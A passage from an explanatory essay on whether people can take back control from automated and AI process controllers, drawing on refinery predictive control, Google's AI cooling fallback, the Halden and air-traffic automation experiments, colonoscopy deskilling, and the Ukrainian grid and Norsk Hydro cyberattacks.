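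These controllers are also difficult to supervise. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed operators' tasks and found that the existing displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not support them in monitoring, diagnosing or controlling the controller. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, the refinery controller in their case kept 20 to 30 variables within limits by adjusting six to eight others. Guerlain and colleagues designed graphical displays to replace the tables. About twenty years later, Elnawawi and colleagues found that the same problems were still common in industry.

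Better displays help only if operators understand what they see, and a correct move can look like a mistake. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, gives an example from a paper machine with two steam pressures and two moisture readings. A disturbance pushes both readings off target, and one of the steam pressures reaches its maximum. The controller lets the first reading, which it could have corrected completely, go below its target because this brings the second one closer. This looks like an overreaction to an operator who is used to separate loops. Forbes and colleagues write that some operators who do not understand a controller turn it off whenever it puzzles them, while others leave everything to it and blame it for whatever goes wrong.

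### Taking over from a plant at its limits

Taking over is hardest when something breaks. For *Plant + Control System + Human* (2003), Krebsbach and Musliner visited more than five refineries and formally observed operations for over a week. Advanced control was either fully on or fully off, and staff typically turned it off in abnormal situations because its assumptions no longer held. Until then, it had been pushing the plant into the furthest "corners" of its range. When an assumption failed, the plant could deteriorate quickly, and the operators had to begin recovery without knowing how much it had already deteriorated.

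Even the basic loops could then hinder the operators. In one incident that Krebsbach and Musliner studied, a faulty blower cut off half the air to a unit, and its temperature fell. The temperature loop was designed for a constant air supply, so it added hot catalyst, which made things worse. The official procedure was to enter an abnormally low target temperature so that the loop would stop. Operators who go back to the lower layers therefore have to know the assumptions built into those layers, as well as how the plant works. Krebsbach and Musliner were helping to develop a system meant to solve such problems, and they offer their observations as anecdotes.

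Richard McCormick, whose firm installs these controllers, made a similar point. He told Hebert (2012), in *Under the Hood with MPC*, that predictive control removes the "safety cushion" that operators leave, and that once the controller is out of service, operators quickly lose the feel for how far to move things. He thought realistic simulators were the best remedy but too expensive for most users. He was speaking from experience and gave no measurements.

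On the other side, operators turn these controllers off all the time, and refineries keep running. Control Global reported that operators at the Mandan refinery in North Dakota turned off most of a predictive controller about a year after it started in 2001, when changes to the process had made its models inaccurate. Boder, who has 39 years in the industry, writes in *Switching off* that operators can go back to manual control in a major disturbance, much as a driver cancels cruise control in a traffic jam. He more often sees them gradually tighten the controller's limits until it has no room left to optimize. Boder regards this as a training problem, and it is a problem for the owner's profits, but it is also an unofficial way for operators to keep a plant in conditions they know how to run.

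I find the refinery evidence fairly reassuring about switching off a controller on an ordinary day, when operators can pick the moment, but much less reassuring about doing so in an emergency. To make the plant easier to take over, engineers have proposed safe parking, which moves a disturbed plant to an intermediate safe operating point instead of shutting it down. But such methods rely on faults specified in advance, as *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* points out, so operators still have to handle new or combined faults.

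### Google's cooling system falls back on rules

In 2016 an AI system began recommending settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators carried them out. The operators found this too much work, so Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind let the system act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and picks those that should use the least energy within the safety limits. It discards any action it is not confident about. The data centre's own control system then checks the instructions against a separate set of limits.

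If the AI breaks a safety constraint, control passes automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time. In either case, the fixed rules that previously ran such cooling systems take over, so nobody has to work the pumps and chillers by hand. Google also deliberately kept the AI to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used and accepted smaller savings as a result, but average savings still reached about 30% within nine months. The AI's choices surprised operators here too, such as making unusually cold water in winter, but operators did not need to be able to imitate them.

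Later experiments show that this kind of fallback can work well. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar algorithm for three months each at a university and a commercial building. They returned control to each site's rule-based controller on alternate days to compare the two in similar weather. The cooling systems used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other, and the two controllers kept within the comfort limits about equally often. By the end, the backup had taken over dozens of times at each site, and the sites' owners knew how much more energy they would use on a day without the AI.

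Luo and colleagues also excluded the first two hours after every handover from their analysis, so that one controller's effects would not count toward the other's results. Two hours of somewhat inefficient cooling matters little in an office, but in a process that can become dangerous within minutes, the state left by the previous controller could decide whether the takeover succeeds.

Some newer designs keep the backup running continuously. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a conventional controller that runs in parallel with the learned one and takes over if the learned one fails, produces settings outside the permitted range or is overruled by an operator. Where a conventional controller can do the job tolerably well, this is clearly better than relying on a person. Yokkaichi could not have used this design, since ENEOS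 chose the column because conventional control could not handle it.

### The measurement nobody has published

No plant appears to have published figures on how well its staff run a process by hand after years under a learned controller. Research on the older predictive controllers does not fill this gap. Ranjan and Kaisare's *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* noted in 2020 that few studies had tried to quantify operators' difficulties with these controllers, and presented a simulated plant built for that purpose. Kluge, Nazir and Manca's *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* argues that operators can learn to handle such systems, but only by practising on many abnormal situations, and found that common industry practice lacked this training.

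*Shadow operator* (2023) describes simulator training in which trainees change the output of a simulated air-separation plant by hand, with an automatic supervisor ready to help. In one run a reading climbed fast and the process began to swing, so the trainee handed control to the supervisor, which eventually brought the plant back to normal. In this training scheme the machine is the fallback for the person, though one trainee's bad run proves little about experienced operators.

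ENEOS could get the missing figures by using the method of the cooling experiments. Its operators could run the column by hand for one day a month, with the AI ready to resume. Even if the whole steam saving disappeared on those days, the plant would lose only about 3% of it over a year. The company could compare steam use and the steadiness of the level on those days with its records from before 2022. It could also compare operators who ran the column before the AI was installed with those who joined afterwards, to see how much of the skill the newcomers had acquired.

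## Reactor operators and others taking back control in experiments

Plants have not published figures on takeovers, but researchers have often staged them on a small scale. In a typical experiment, a person supervises an automatic system that works properly for a while and then fails, and the experimenter measures how quickly and how well the person responds. Because some participants get more automation than others, researchers can test Bainbridge's prediction that supervisors will take over badly.

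### Eighteen studies combined

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does. In a hospital, a machine with a low degree of automation might only draw attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms. As the degree rises, it would also diagnose the patient, then recommend a treatment, and finally give the treatment through an automatic infusion pump.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize a meta-analysis that Onnasch led in 2014 of 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. With more automation, people did better at routine work and found it less demanding. But when the automation failed, those who had relied on more of it did worse and understood the situation less well. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

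Few of the original studies had reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation and the results within each study. It then scored how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). The average score was +0.51 for routine performance, across 16 studies, and −0.34 for performance after a failure, across nine studies, five of which showed a decline. These scores measure how consistent the pattern was but not how much it mattered, since a score of −1 could come from a one-second delay or a disaster.

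The decline seemed to be steepest where the machine went from explaining the situation to choosing the action. In the six studies that compared these two kinds of automation, the score after a failure was −0.90. This is the most worrying figure in the analysis for anyone planning to take over from an optimizer, because an optimizer chooses actions. But the evidence for it is thin because, judging by the individual results, only two of those six studies measured what people did after a failure. Students were also the participants in all but four of the 18 studies, and a student with an hour's training has much less skill to fall back on than a plant operator.

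### Reactor crews at Halden

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway, has a laboratory where professional operators run simulated nuclear plants. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning revisited three studies from this laboratory and one from a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. They had expected to find the lumberjack effect.

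In the 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of full reactor power. It handled the control actions and basic monitoring, while the operators helped when something failed. The operators were not used to automation that ran the whole plant. This arrangement should have been the most likely to put them out of the loop, meaning that they lost track of what the automatic system was doing.

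The researchers searched the data for unusually poor performance and asked experts to filter the results. They could also draw on video, simulator logs, interviews, and a button that an expert pressed to mark when a crew seemed to have lost track. This left 17 probable out-of-the-loop events. Experts analysed each one, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the loss of performance they had expected was "absent".

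This is good news for human fallback, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of an experiment with other aims. The experimenters varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, but not the degree of automation, so there were no crews who had started the plant by hand for comparison. The study found no clear case of harm from the automation, but it couldn't rule harm out.

Two other experiments did vary the degree of automation. Nuclear operators work from written procedures, and both experiments used computer systems that could carry out some of the steps for them. At the French simulator, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures under normal conditions, and they handled failures no worse. However, most of them were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

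Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported the other experiment, which Halden ran in 2002. Eight licensed crews each worked with four degrees of automation, starting from none. In every scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. A disturbance later triggered the relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown then triggered it again. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve quickly to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant. This solution was not obvious, and some crews found it late while others were unable to solve the scenario.

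More automation did not make the crews significantly slower or worse at dealing with the stuck valve, and by the experimenters' measure it improved their awareness of the situation. However, the operators reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures with more automation, and they rated their cooperation with the system lower.

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

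### Whether the automation had failed

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested their model. Their main objection was that the fault was in a plant valve, while the automation, a computer system that ran the procedures, kept working as designed. They argued that it would be unsurprising if a working assistant did not make people worse at handling a fault somewhere else. A proper test would have switched the assistant off without warning, or had it recommend a wrong step.

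They also pointed out that the study had not measured routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance when something goes wrong. They doubted its measure of how well crews understood the situation. Operators had rated the importance of various readings after each scenario, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought the operators' complaints deserved more weight because they fit the model.

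Their remaining objection was that eight crews might be too few, and a rough calculation supports this. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or larger. An experiment of this size would probably miss a smaller loss, which could still be serious in a reactor.

Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. By their calculation, this gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. They still found no effect on the crews' response times or task performance. This largely answers the complaint about too little data, at least for large and medium effects, but it does not change the kind of failure the crews faced.

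The two researchers took up that question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which drew 15 commentaries. They argued that a narrow definition of failure leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, the software worked as designed but acted on bad data from a failed sensor. To any pilot, the automation was not working. Skraaning and Jamieson called such cases systemic failures, to distinguish them from the simple loss of an automatic function. Commentators who sorted the failures used in driving experiments into these categories found only two studies with a systemic failure.

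On this definition, the stuck valve at Halden looks more like a real test. The automated procedure could not continue past the step that required the valve to be closed, so for the crew the automation had stopped working. Even a commentator who rejected the study's conclusions accepted that this represented many real failures. But it was a mild failure, because a system that stops at a step it cannot complete is easier to deal with than one that keeps running on false data with no sign of a problem.

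The commentaries raised another problem that affects both sides. Most experiments put several failures into one session. People often miss the first and then get better because they have learned to expect more failures. The Halden crews faced a stuck valve in every scenario. An operator who takes over from a controller after four years without a failure is always dealing with a first failure, and few experiments have studied first failures on their own.

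The laboratory finding still seems to hold. When a machine that has been choosing the actions suddenly stops, people with little training tend to do worse than if it had only been giving them information. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that this happens with every kind of worker and failure. The Halden results are the best evidence that trained crews can avoid the effect, but they come from one small experiment with a mild failure and an exploratory study with no comparison group. Nobody in the dispute had tested a professional crew whose automation worked for months and then misled them. Anyone writing a fallback plan has reason to expect some loss of performance and to test for it, because the studies don't give a figure that would apply to a real plant.

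It may also be hard to say how automated a real plant is. In a 1998 study at Halden, a team of experts classified six scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications by counting the automatic devices' actions and measuring how long the devices were active. Different formulas gave different answers, and almost any classification of a scenario was possible. A rule such as "keep automation at a medium level" is easy to apply in a laboratory task with three settings, but refinery staff might not be able to tell whether they were following it.

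The same laboratory has tested one of Bainbridge's remedies, which was to make the machine's decisions easy to follow. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, describe three experiments with licensed crews in which the displays showed what the automation was doing. This appeared to help in the two experiments where the automation consisted of individual controllers and safety devices, but it did not help in the third, where the automation took over running the plant by carrying out procedures. The third result is discouraging because the automation in that experiment is more like the systems people now want to supervise.

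### Twelve seconds in simulated air traffic control

A larger experiment shows how big the effect can be when the automation itself fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 university students directed simulated air traffic. They had to find pairs of aircraft that would come within five nautical miles of each other at the same altitude, and move one of them out of the way. They all first learned to do this by hand.

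Half of the students then got automation that only highlighted possible conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. These students still had to decide whether a pair would come too close, and to act if so. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in total. In both groups, the automation handled 24 correctly and missed the same six.

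Students whose automation normally did everything took an average of 12.1 seconds longer than the highlighting group to deal with a conflict that the automation had missed. The effect size was 0.46. If the times were normally distributed, a randomly chosen student from the highlighting group would have been faster than one from the other group about 63% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they caught.

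Whether twelve seconds matters depends on the process. An airliner at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation. Nobody would notice twelve seconds at the Yokkaichi column, where people used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes.

Some of the difference may have arisen because students in the highlighting group were used to acting and so intervened more readily, even if they understood the traffic no better. They also raised more false alarms, intervening when two aircraft would have passed safely. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well the students understood the traffic, so the experiment cannot separate readiness to act from loss of understanding.

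The students also rated their own state, including workload and fatigue, every three minutes on scales from 1 to 10. For each point that a student's workload rose above that student's own average, the odds of catching a missed conflict were 1.75 times lower. For each point of fatigue, they were 1.40 times lower. A control room supervisor could use such ratings to hand work to a colleague before performance drops. But several of these relationships are unstable. For example, an earlier experiment by the same group found that people responded more slowly after their trust in the automation rose, while in the new one a rise in trust went with catching more of the missed conflicts.

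Even a short wait can slow people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judged whether the autopilot's changes followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. People reacted more slowly after the longer gaps, and they looked around the display less while they waited. The study was small and the task artificial. The longest gap was only a minute and a half, while supervisors of reliable automation may wait for weeks. The data don't show whether the slowing keeps growing over such periods or soon levels off.

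### Doctors after three months with AI

All of these experiments lasted hours at most, so although people could lose track of a process, they didn't have time to lose a skill. The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

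*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

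Three months is a very short time for experts to lose a fifth of their detection rate, and the fall has other possible explanations. The researchers used past records and did not assign anyone to work with or without AI. HMP Global Learning Network reports that AI exposure still predicted a lower rate after adjusting for patients' age and sex, so changes in those probably don't explain the fall. But the patients could have differed in other ways, and the detection rate might already have been falling.

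Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, with or without AI. Osmani's figures also imply that the doctors used AI in about 734 of the later examinations. If they tended to use it on the patients who seemed most likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find.

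The size of the fall is also surprising because this AI only points things out. The doctor still steers the camera, decides what each spot is and removes it if necessary. The degree of automation is therefore low, and we would expect little harm based on the 2014 meta-analysis. Either people lose the habit of searching much faster than they lose the ability to act, or something other than AI caused part of the decline. The first explanation is plausible, since the AI had been doing the searching for them. If so, the doctors had mostly lost a habit they might recover in days, rather than a skill that takes years to rebuild. We cannot distinguish these possibilities from a study that ends after three months.

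A prospective trial can rule out some of the alternatives. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues ran one with doctors at different levels of experience (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Its design treats learning and deskilling as effects AI might have at the same time, which seems right. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, 2025). Their study included only six doctors and, like the Polish one, looked back at records, so its result is no firmer.

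If AI does help beginners, this may be because they still do the whole examination themselves while the machine shows them what they missed. Operators who join a plant after a controller has taken over don't get that practice.

### Every takeover was of something familiar

In all of these studies, people took back work that people already knew how to do. Crews start reactors from cold as part of their normal work, and the Halden operators had written procedures to follow for testing the relief valves. The students had practised separating aircraft by hand before they got any automation, and a missed conflict looked the same as the ones they had practised on. The Polish doctors were looking at the same kind of bowel as before. Of the five conditions for a successful takeover, these studies mostly test whether people notice in time and whether they have the skill and an up-to-date picture of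 the situation. The fifth condition, that people can run the system in the state they inherit, was met from the start.

In none of these experiments did people take over a system in a state that only a machine had ever run, as they might have to with a superhuman optimizer. In that case, the students' twelve seconds and the doctors' six percentage points would probably be too optimistic a guide, because those people had lost at most attention or practice and still had a method that worked. Operators who inherit an unfamiliar state might have to find a method first. Chess players have faced a similar problem in experiments where a weaker player continues a game from a position that a superhuman engine has reached.

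## Two organizations that went back to manual: Ukraine's power grid and Norsk Hydro

Laboratory takeovers last minutes or hours, but in two real emergencies people had to work without their usual computers for weeks or months, and they largely managed it. Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015, and hackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, in March 2019. The computers ran ordinary software rather than AI, but the staff still had to take over the machines' work without warning.

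### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine within half an hour. The fullest official account is *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) by ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, which interviewed the companies' staff. The attackers used stolen login details to take over the dispatchers' workstations. The dispatchers' keyboards and mice stopped working, but they could watch on their screens as the attackers opened circuit breakers at one substation after another. The attackers operated breakers at more than 50 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power.

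The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They wiped computers, changed passwords and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations so badly that even the manufacturer could not repair them. They cut one company's internal phone links to its substations and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

The companies took their control software offline and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand. That restored power in six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025). Some places had power back sooner. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) notes that one of the three companies told customers that 30 substations had been disconnected for three hours.

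The companies had no plan for such an attack. ICS-CERT attributes the quick recovery to their experience running the network manually, and warns that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation. It also helped that the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, as E&E News reported.

The job itself was also fairly ordinary. Robert Lee and Tim Conway, who helped investigate the attack, point out in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the operators already knew what to do when lightning or a breakdown put equipment out of action. A breaker is either open or closed, and the crews were putting the network back as it had been that morning. The attack hit only local distribution, so they did not also have to balance the country's electricity supply and demand.

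Lee and Conway object to calling the six-hour restoration a defensive success. Staff then had to run the system without much of its automation for almost a year. In March 2016, ICS-CERT found that all three companies were still operating under constraints.

### Whether a larger grid could do the same

The attack led American regulators to ask whether their utilities could manage without remote control. FERC (2017), the federal energy regulator, and the industry's reliability body studied eight utilities. All eight said they could restore power after a blackout without their control software by sending staff to the substations, but that it would take longer.

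This is only partly reassuring. FERC deliberately picked utilities it considered competent, some of which had been through blackouts or hurricanes. It reviewed their plans and visited them, but did not ask anyone to switch the software off. It also found that restoring power by hand could take longer than the batteries substations rely on in a blackout would last, so it recommended longer-lasting backup power.

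NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) considered a worse case, in which several regions completely lose their control software for several days. NATF, an association of transmission companies, compared manual operation to driving on a spare tire. It works less well than normal operation and cannot continue indefinitely, partly because the people doing the software's work also have to repair the damage. NATF surveyed the industry about what it would need most, and voice communication ranked first, ahead of any way of monitoring or controlling the grid.

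The number of people may be the hardest limit on manual operation. Marty Edwards, then the director of ICS-CERT, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one "scattered across multiple states". As an illustration, if a crew needed an hour to drive to a substation and restore it, nine crews could restore 50 substations in six hours. If an attack opened the breakers at 1,000 substations, they would need more than four and a half days. Attackers can avoid this limit by using software. Lee and Conway say that the 2015 attack took about 20 people 45 minutes, and that a year later the same groups had software that could do the job in 45 seconds.

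Some Americans wanted to bring back older equipment. E&E News reported on a bill to spend $11.5 million studying non-digital controls, and on three security experts who recalled Fred, a utility worker who slept at his substation and changed the settings when someone told him to. They argued that the most important parts of the grid might need workers like him again. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called the idea "a step backward" and wanted companies to fix their software instead. But a utility has reason to pay for both, because better software security reduces the number of successful attacks and manual controls help after an attack succeeds.

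### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro had 35,000 employees and 170 sites in 40 countries (IMD's *Northmen vs. pirates* lists 160 sites). Early on 19 March 2019, ransomware began encrypting files on its computers. The company shut down its networks and servers to stop the spread, and announced the same day that it was switching to manual operation "as far as possible" and that nobody had been hurt. It refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups.

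The attack's effects differed greatly between parts of the company. The energy business and the bauxite and alumina business ran normally throughout. The primary metal smelters kept up production with more manual work. Several plants that roll or extrude aluminium stopped on the first day. Rolling soon recovered, but two days after the attack the extrusion division was at about half its normal capacity, even though Hydro had restarted some plants and was using stock to keep deliveries going.

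A week after the attack, according to Hydro (2019), three of that division's four units were producing at 70–80% of their normal rate, while the fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill. Two days later, Hydro's *Update on cyber-attack March 28* reported 80–85% for the three units and 40–50% for Building Systems. In April, Argus Media reported that the three units were at 85% and Building Systems was at about 60%, and that plants were still using many workarounds.

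Much of this had little to do with anyone's skill at running machines. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, two Hydro managers explain that production was not directly connected to the company's main computer network, so most factories could keep working at first. Norwegian law required the hydropower stations to keep their systems separate, and they escaped the attack. But the factories lost their customer lists and order books, which probably explains why the extrusion plants suffered most. A smelter can make much the same metal every day, but an extrusion plant cuts and shapes aluminium to order, so it needs to know what customers have ordered.

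At most plants, staff went through wastepaper baskets looking for printouts. The plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium carried on almost as usual because its sales manager, who distrusted the computer system, had printed out all the orders every Monday and put them in a ring binder.

Some plants had to work machines by hand. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, said that certain machines were so automated that "nobody in the workforce had experience of running them manually". Retired employees came back to offer help, but accounts differ on what they contributed. Briggs (2019) says in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* that they knew the old paper system, while Molland spoke of their skill with the machinery. Briggs's article was published by Microsoft, which Hydro had hired to help. Molland thought newspapers exaggerated in saying that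 pensioners had saved the company. In many cases production lines had to stop, according to the BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m*. Hydro said on the day of the attack that the stoppages happened because it could not connect to the production systems.

Molland said that most of the company had to work without its computers for six to eight weeks. Hydro later put the total cost at about 800 million kroner. The first full week cost 300–350 million, mostly in lost sales from the extrusion division. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets* gives an underlying operating profit of 3,359 million kroner for the year, so the cost of the attack was equal to nearly a quarter of that profit, before insurance. The company could survive the loss, but it was large even though the fallback worked fairly well.

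### What the two recoveries depended on

The first of the five conditions for a successful takeover took almost no effort to meet in either case. The Ukrainian dispatchers watched the attack on their screens, and Hydro's computers displayed a ransom note. Operators get no such clear warning when an optimizer is slowly going wrong.

The others depended on circumstances that may not last. Staff needed equipment they could work by hand and someone who had done it before. They were also returning to a familiar state, either a network with its breakers closed or a factory making its usual products. Their customers could manage with less for a while, unlike a hospital patient on a ventilator. People waited six hours for electricity and longer for window frames.

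The people who have run a plant by hand leave gradually. Suppose a plant automates a machine today, careers last 40 years, and the staff are spread evenly over all ages. After 20 years, half of them will have run the machine by hand. A shift of four people will still include at least one of them 94% of the time, so managers may not see a problem. After 30 years the figure is 68%, and after 40 it is zero. Retired staff can extend the period a little, if they are well enough and willing to come. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that someone who last touched the controls 25 years ago can still use them.

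A contractor can remove a machine's hand controls in an afternoon, and after that even an experienced operator can't run it manually. Molland thought Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to put some back. Restoring controls is easier than replacing lost experience, but a company can only do it before an emergency.

Familiar operating states and tolerance for lower output have little to do with the age of the workforce. An optimizer can remove the first within months by moving the process into states the operators don't know. It can also reduce the second if the owner uses it to run with less stock, since stock helped keep Hydro's deliveries going. Even a young workforce with a full set of hand controls could then be unable to take over.

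### A test of 72 hours without AI

A proposal from the effective altruism movement would require organizations to show in advance that they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice, while keeping errors within an agreed range. The proposal includes details for a chemical plant.

The plan begins with triggers for switching the AI off or limiting it to advice. Technical triggers include faulty sensor data, control actions that make the process swing, and a reading near the limit at which the safety system would shut the plant down. Operators could also act on a suspicion that something is wrong. The operator at the console would have written authority to switch the AI off without consulting anyone. The shift supervisor would decide how long it stayed off and whether to shut the process down. The security team would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision.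 The plant would set a deadline, such as stabilizing the process without AI within 30 minutes. The AI would return in stages, at first only giving advice while people ran the process.

The written authority would fix a weakness at Yokkaichi, where nervous operators phoned a colleague before stopping the AI. It would presumably lead to more unnecessary stops, but each would also give the operators some practice.

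The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical high-pressure distillation column that has had an AI optimizer for three years. The operators expect to stabilize it by hand in 15 to 30 minutes but find that they may need considerably longer. One of them has seen the column run without the optimizer only on training slides. The example is a plausible guess at what a drill would reveal, but it isn't evidence of how long a real takeover takes.

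Hydro's experience makes a better case for drills. The company had planned and practised for a cyberattack, though not for one on this scale. If each plant had also run its machines for one shift with the computers off, some would have discovered that nobody there had ever run certain machines by hand, and they could have asked retired staff to teach their successors before the attack. The Ukrainian companies did well without a plan or a drill because their crews got the practice from ordinary repairs. Highly automated plants can't count on repairs to provide that practice. FERC already recommends that utilities practise restoring power without their control software.

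### What a drill would measure, and its price

A drill of this kind would give a plant several figures that no plant has published, including the time needed to reach stable manual control, the output and quality afterwards, and the number of people required. Because seventy-two hours covers nine eight-hour shifts, the plant could not pass by putting its best team on duty for an afternoon.

But the plant also has to decide what counts as passing. Two days into the attack, Hydro's extrusion division was at about half its capacity. That might be acceptable for aluminium but would be a disaster for a water supply. If the test only requires stability and safety, an organization could pass while failing the people who depend on it. Three days is also short compared with six to eight weeks at Hydro or almost a year in Ukraine, so the test would probably miss the decline that NATF expects once staff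 have used up their overtime and postponed their maintenance.

One success is also weak evidence. If a plant passes four drills in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence, treating the drills as independent). Twelve straight passes would lower that limit to 22%. Plants would learn more from the measurements than from counting passes.

Going without the AI for three days loses a plant 0.8% of a year's savings, or 3.3% if it holds a drill every quarter, provided that the drills cause no accidents or spoiled batches. Staff time may cost more. Minnkota's *Controlled chaos* describes a two-day exercise in which more than 100 people at one American utility responded to imaginary grid emergencies. That took about 200 working days if they all attended throughout, even though nobody switched anything off. Smaller organizations may not have enough people. The organizers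 of the same exercise offer a reduced version for utilities short of staff, according to MRO's *GridEx VIII new tools more players and options for every sized utility*.

### What a drill would miss

People who know that a drill starts on Monday have rested, read the procedures and checked the radios. MRO's *Adding realism to back up control center drills* advises utilities to discuss how a real event would differ from the scheduled exercise, and calls this the most valuable part of preparing one. In Ukraine, the phones would have been the difference between a drill and the real event. Utility Dive reported that participants in an earlier North American exercise agreed that losing communications would essentially halt grid restoration, so even a tabletop discussion can reveal a serious weakness if someone thinks to include it.

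An announced drill also gives staff no practice in noticing that the AI has gone wrong. And it tests one organization while its neighbours, suppliers and contractors work normally. If many organizations relied on the same general-purpose AI and lost it on the same day, they would all be looking for the same spare people.

When a superhuman AI runs a plant, a manual-control drill is of little use if operators first return the plant to familiar conditions. The drill would have to start from whatever conditions the AI was running, at a time the operators did not choose. This is also the most dangerous kind of drill, because an inexperienced crew would be taking a real process through an unfamiliar change. A plant would be wise to try the drill on a simulator first, and to keep the AI ready to resume control during drills on the real process.

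## Two refineries that exploded while idle or shutting down

Plans to take over from an automatic system usually rely on people being able to at least stop the process if everything else fails. Two American refineries had explosions in units that had already stopped production. The unit at Torrance, California, was idle when the explosion happened in February 2015, and operators were shutting down a similar unit at Superior, Wisconsin, when the explosion happened there in April 2018. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, reported its investigations in *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) and *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022).

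### Fuel on one side, air on the other

Both accidents happened in fluid catalytic cracking units, which break heavy oil into lighter products, mainly gasoline. The oil vaporizes when it meets a hot powdered catalyst, and the two travel together into a vessel called the reactor. The vapour then goes to a distillation column, called the main column, which separates the products. The catalyst, now coated with carbon, drops through a pipe into a second vessel, the regenerator, where air burns off the carbon. The catalyst then returns to the oil.

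The unit therefore has fuel on one side and air on the other, with pipes connecting them. Valves in these pipes control the flow of catalyst but do not seal against gas. While the unit runs, the moving catalyst keeps the two sides mostly apart. Gas flowing through the catalyst powder makes it behave like a liquid, and a tall column of it in the pipe creates a pressure difference that stops gas from flowing the wrong way. When the catalyst stops circulating, it settles within minutes and the pressure difference disappears. Gas can then pass between the grains, because about 40% of settled catalyst is empty space.

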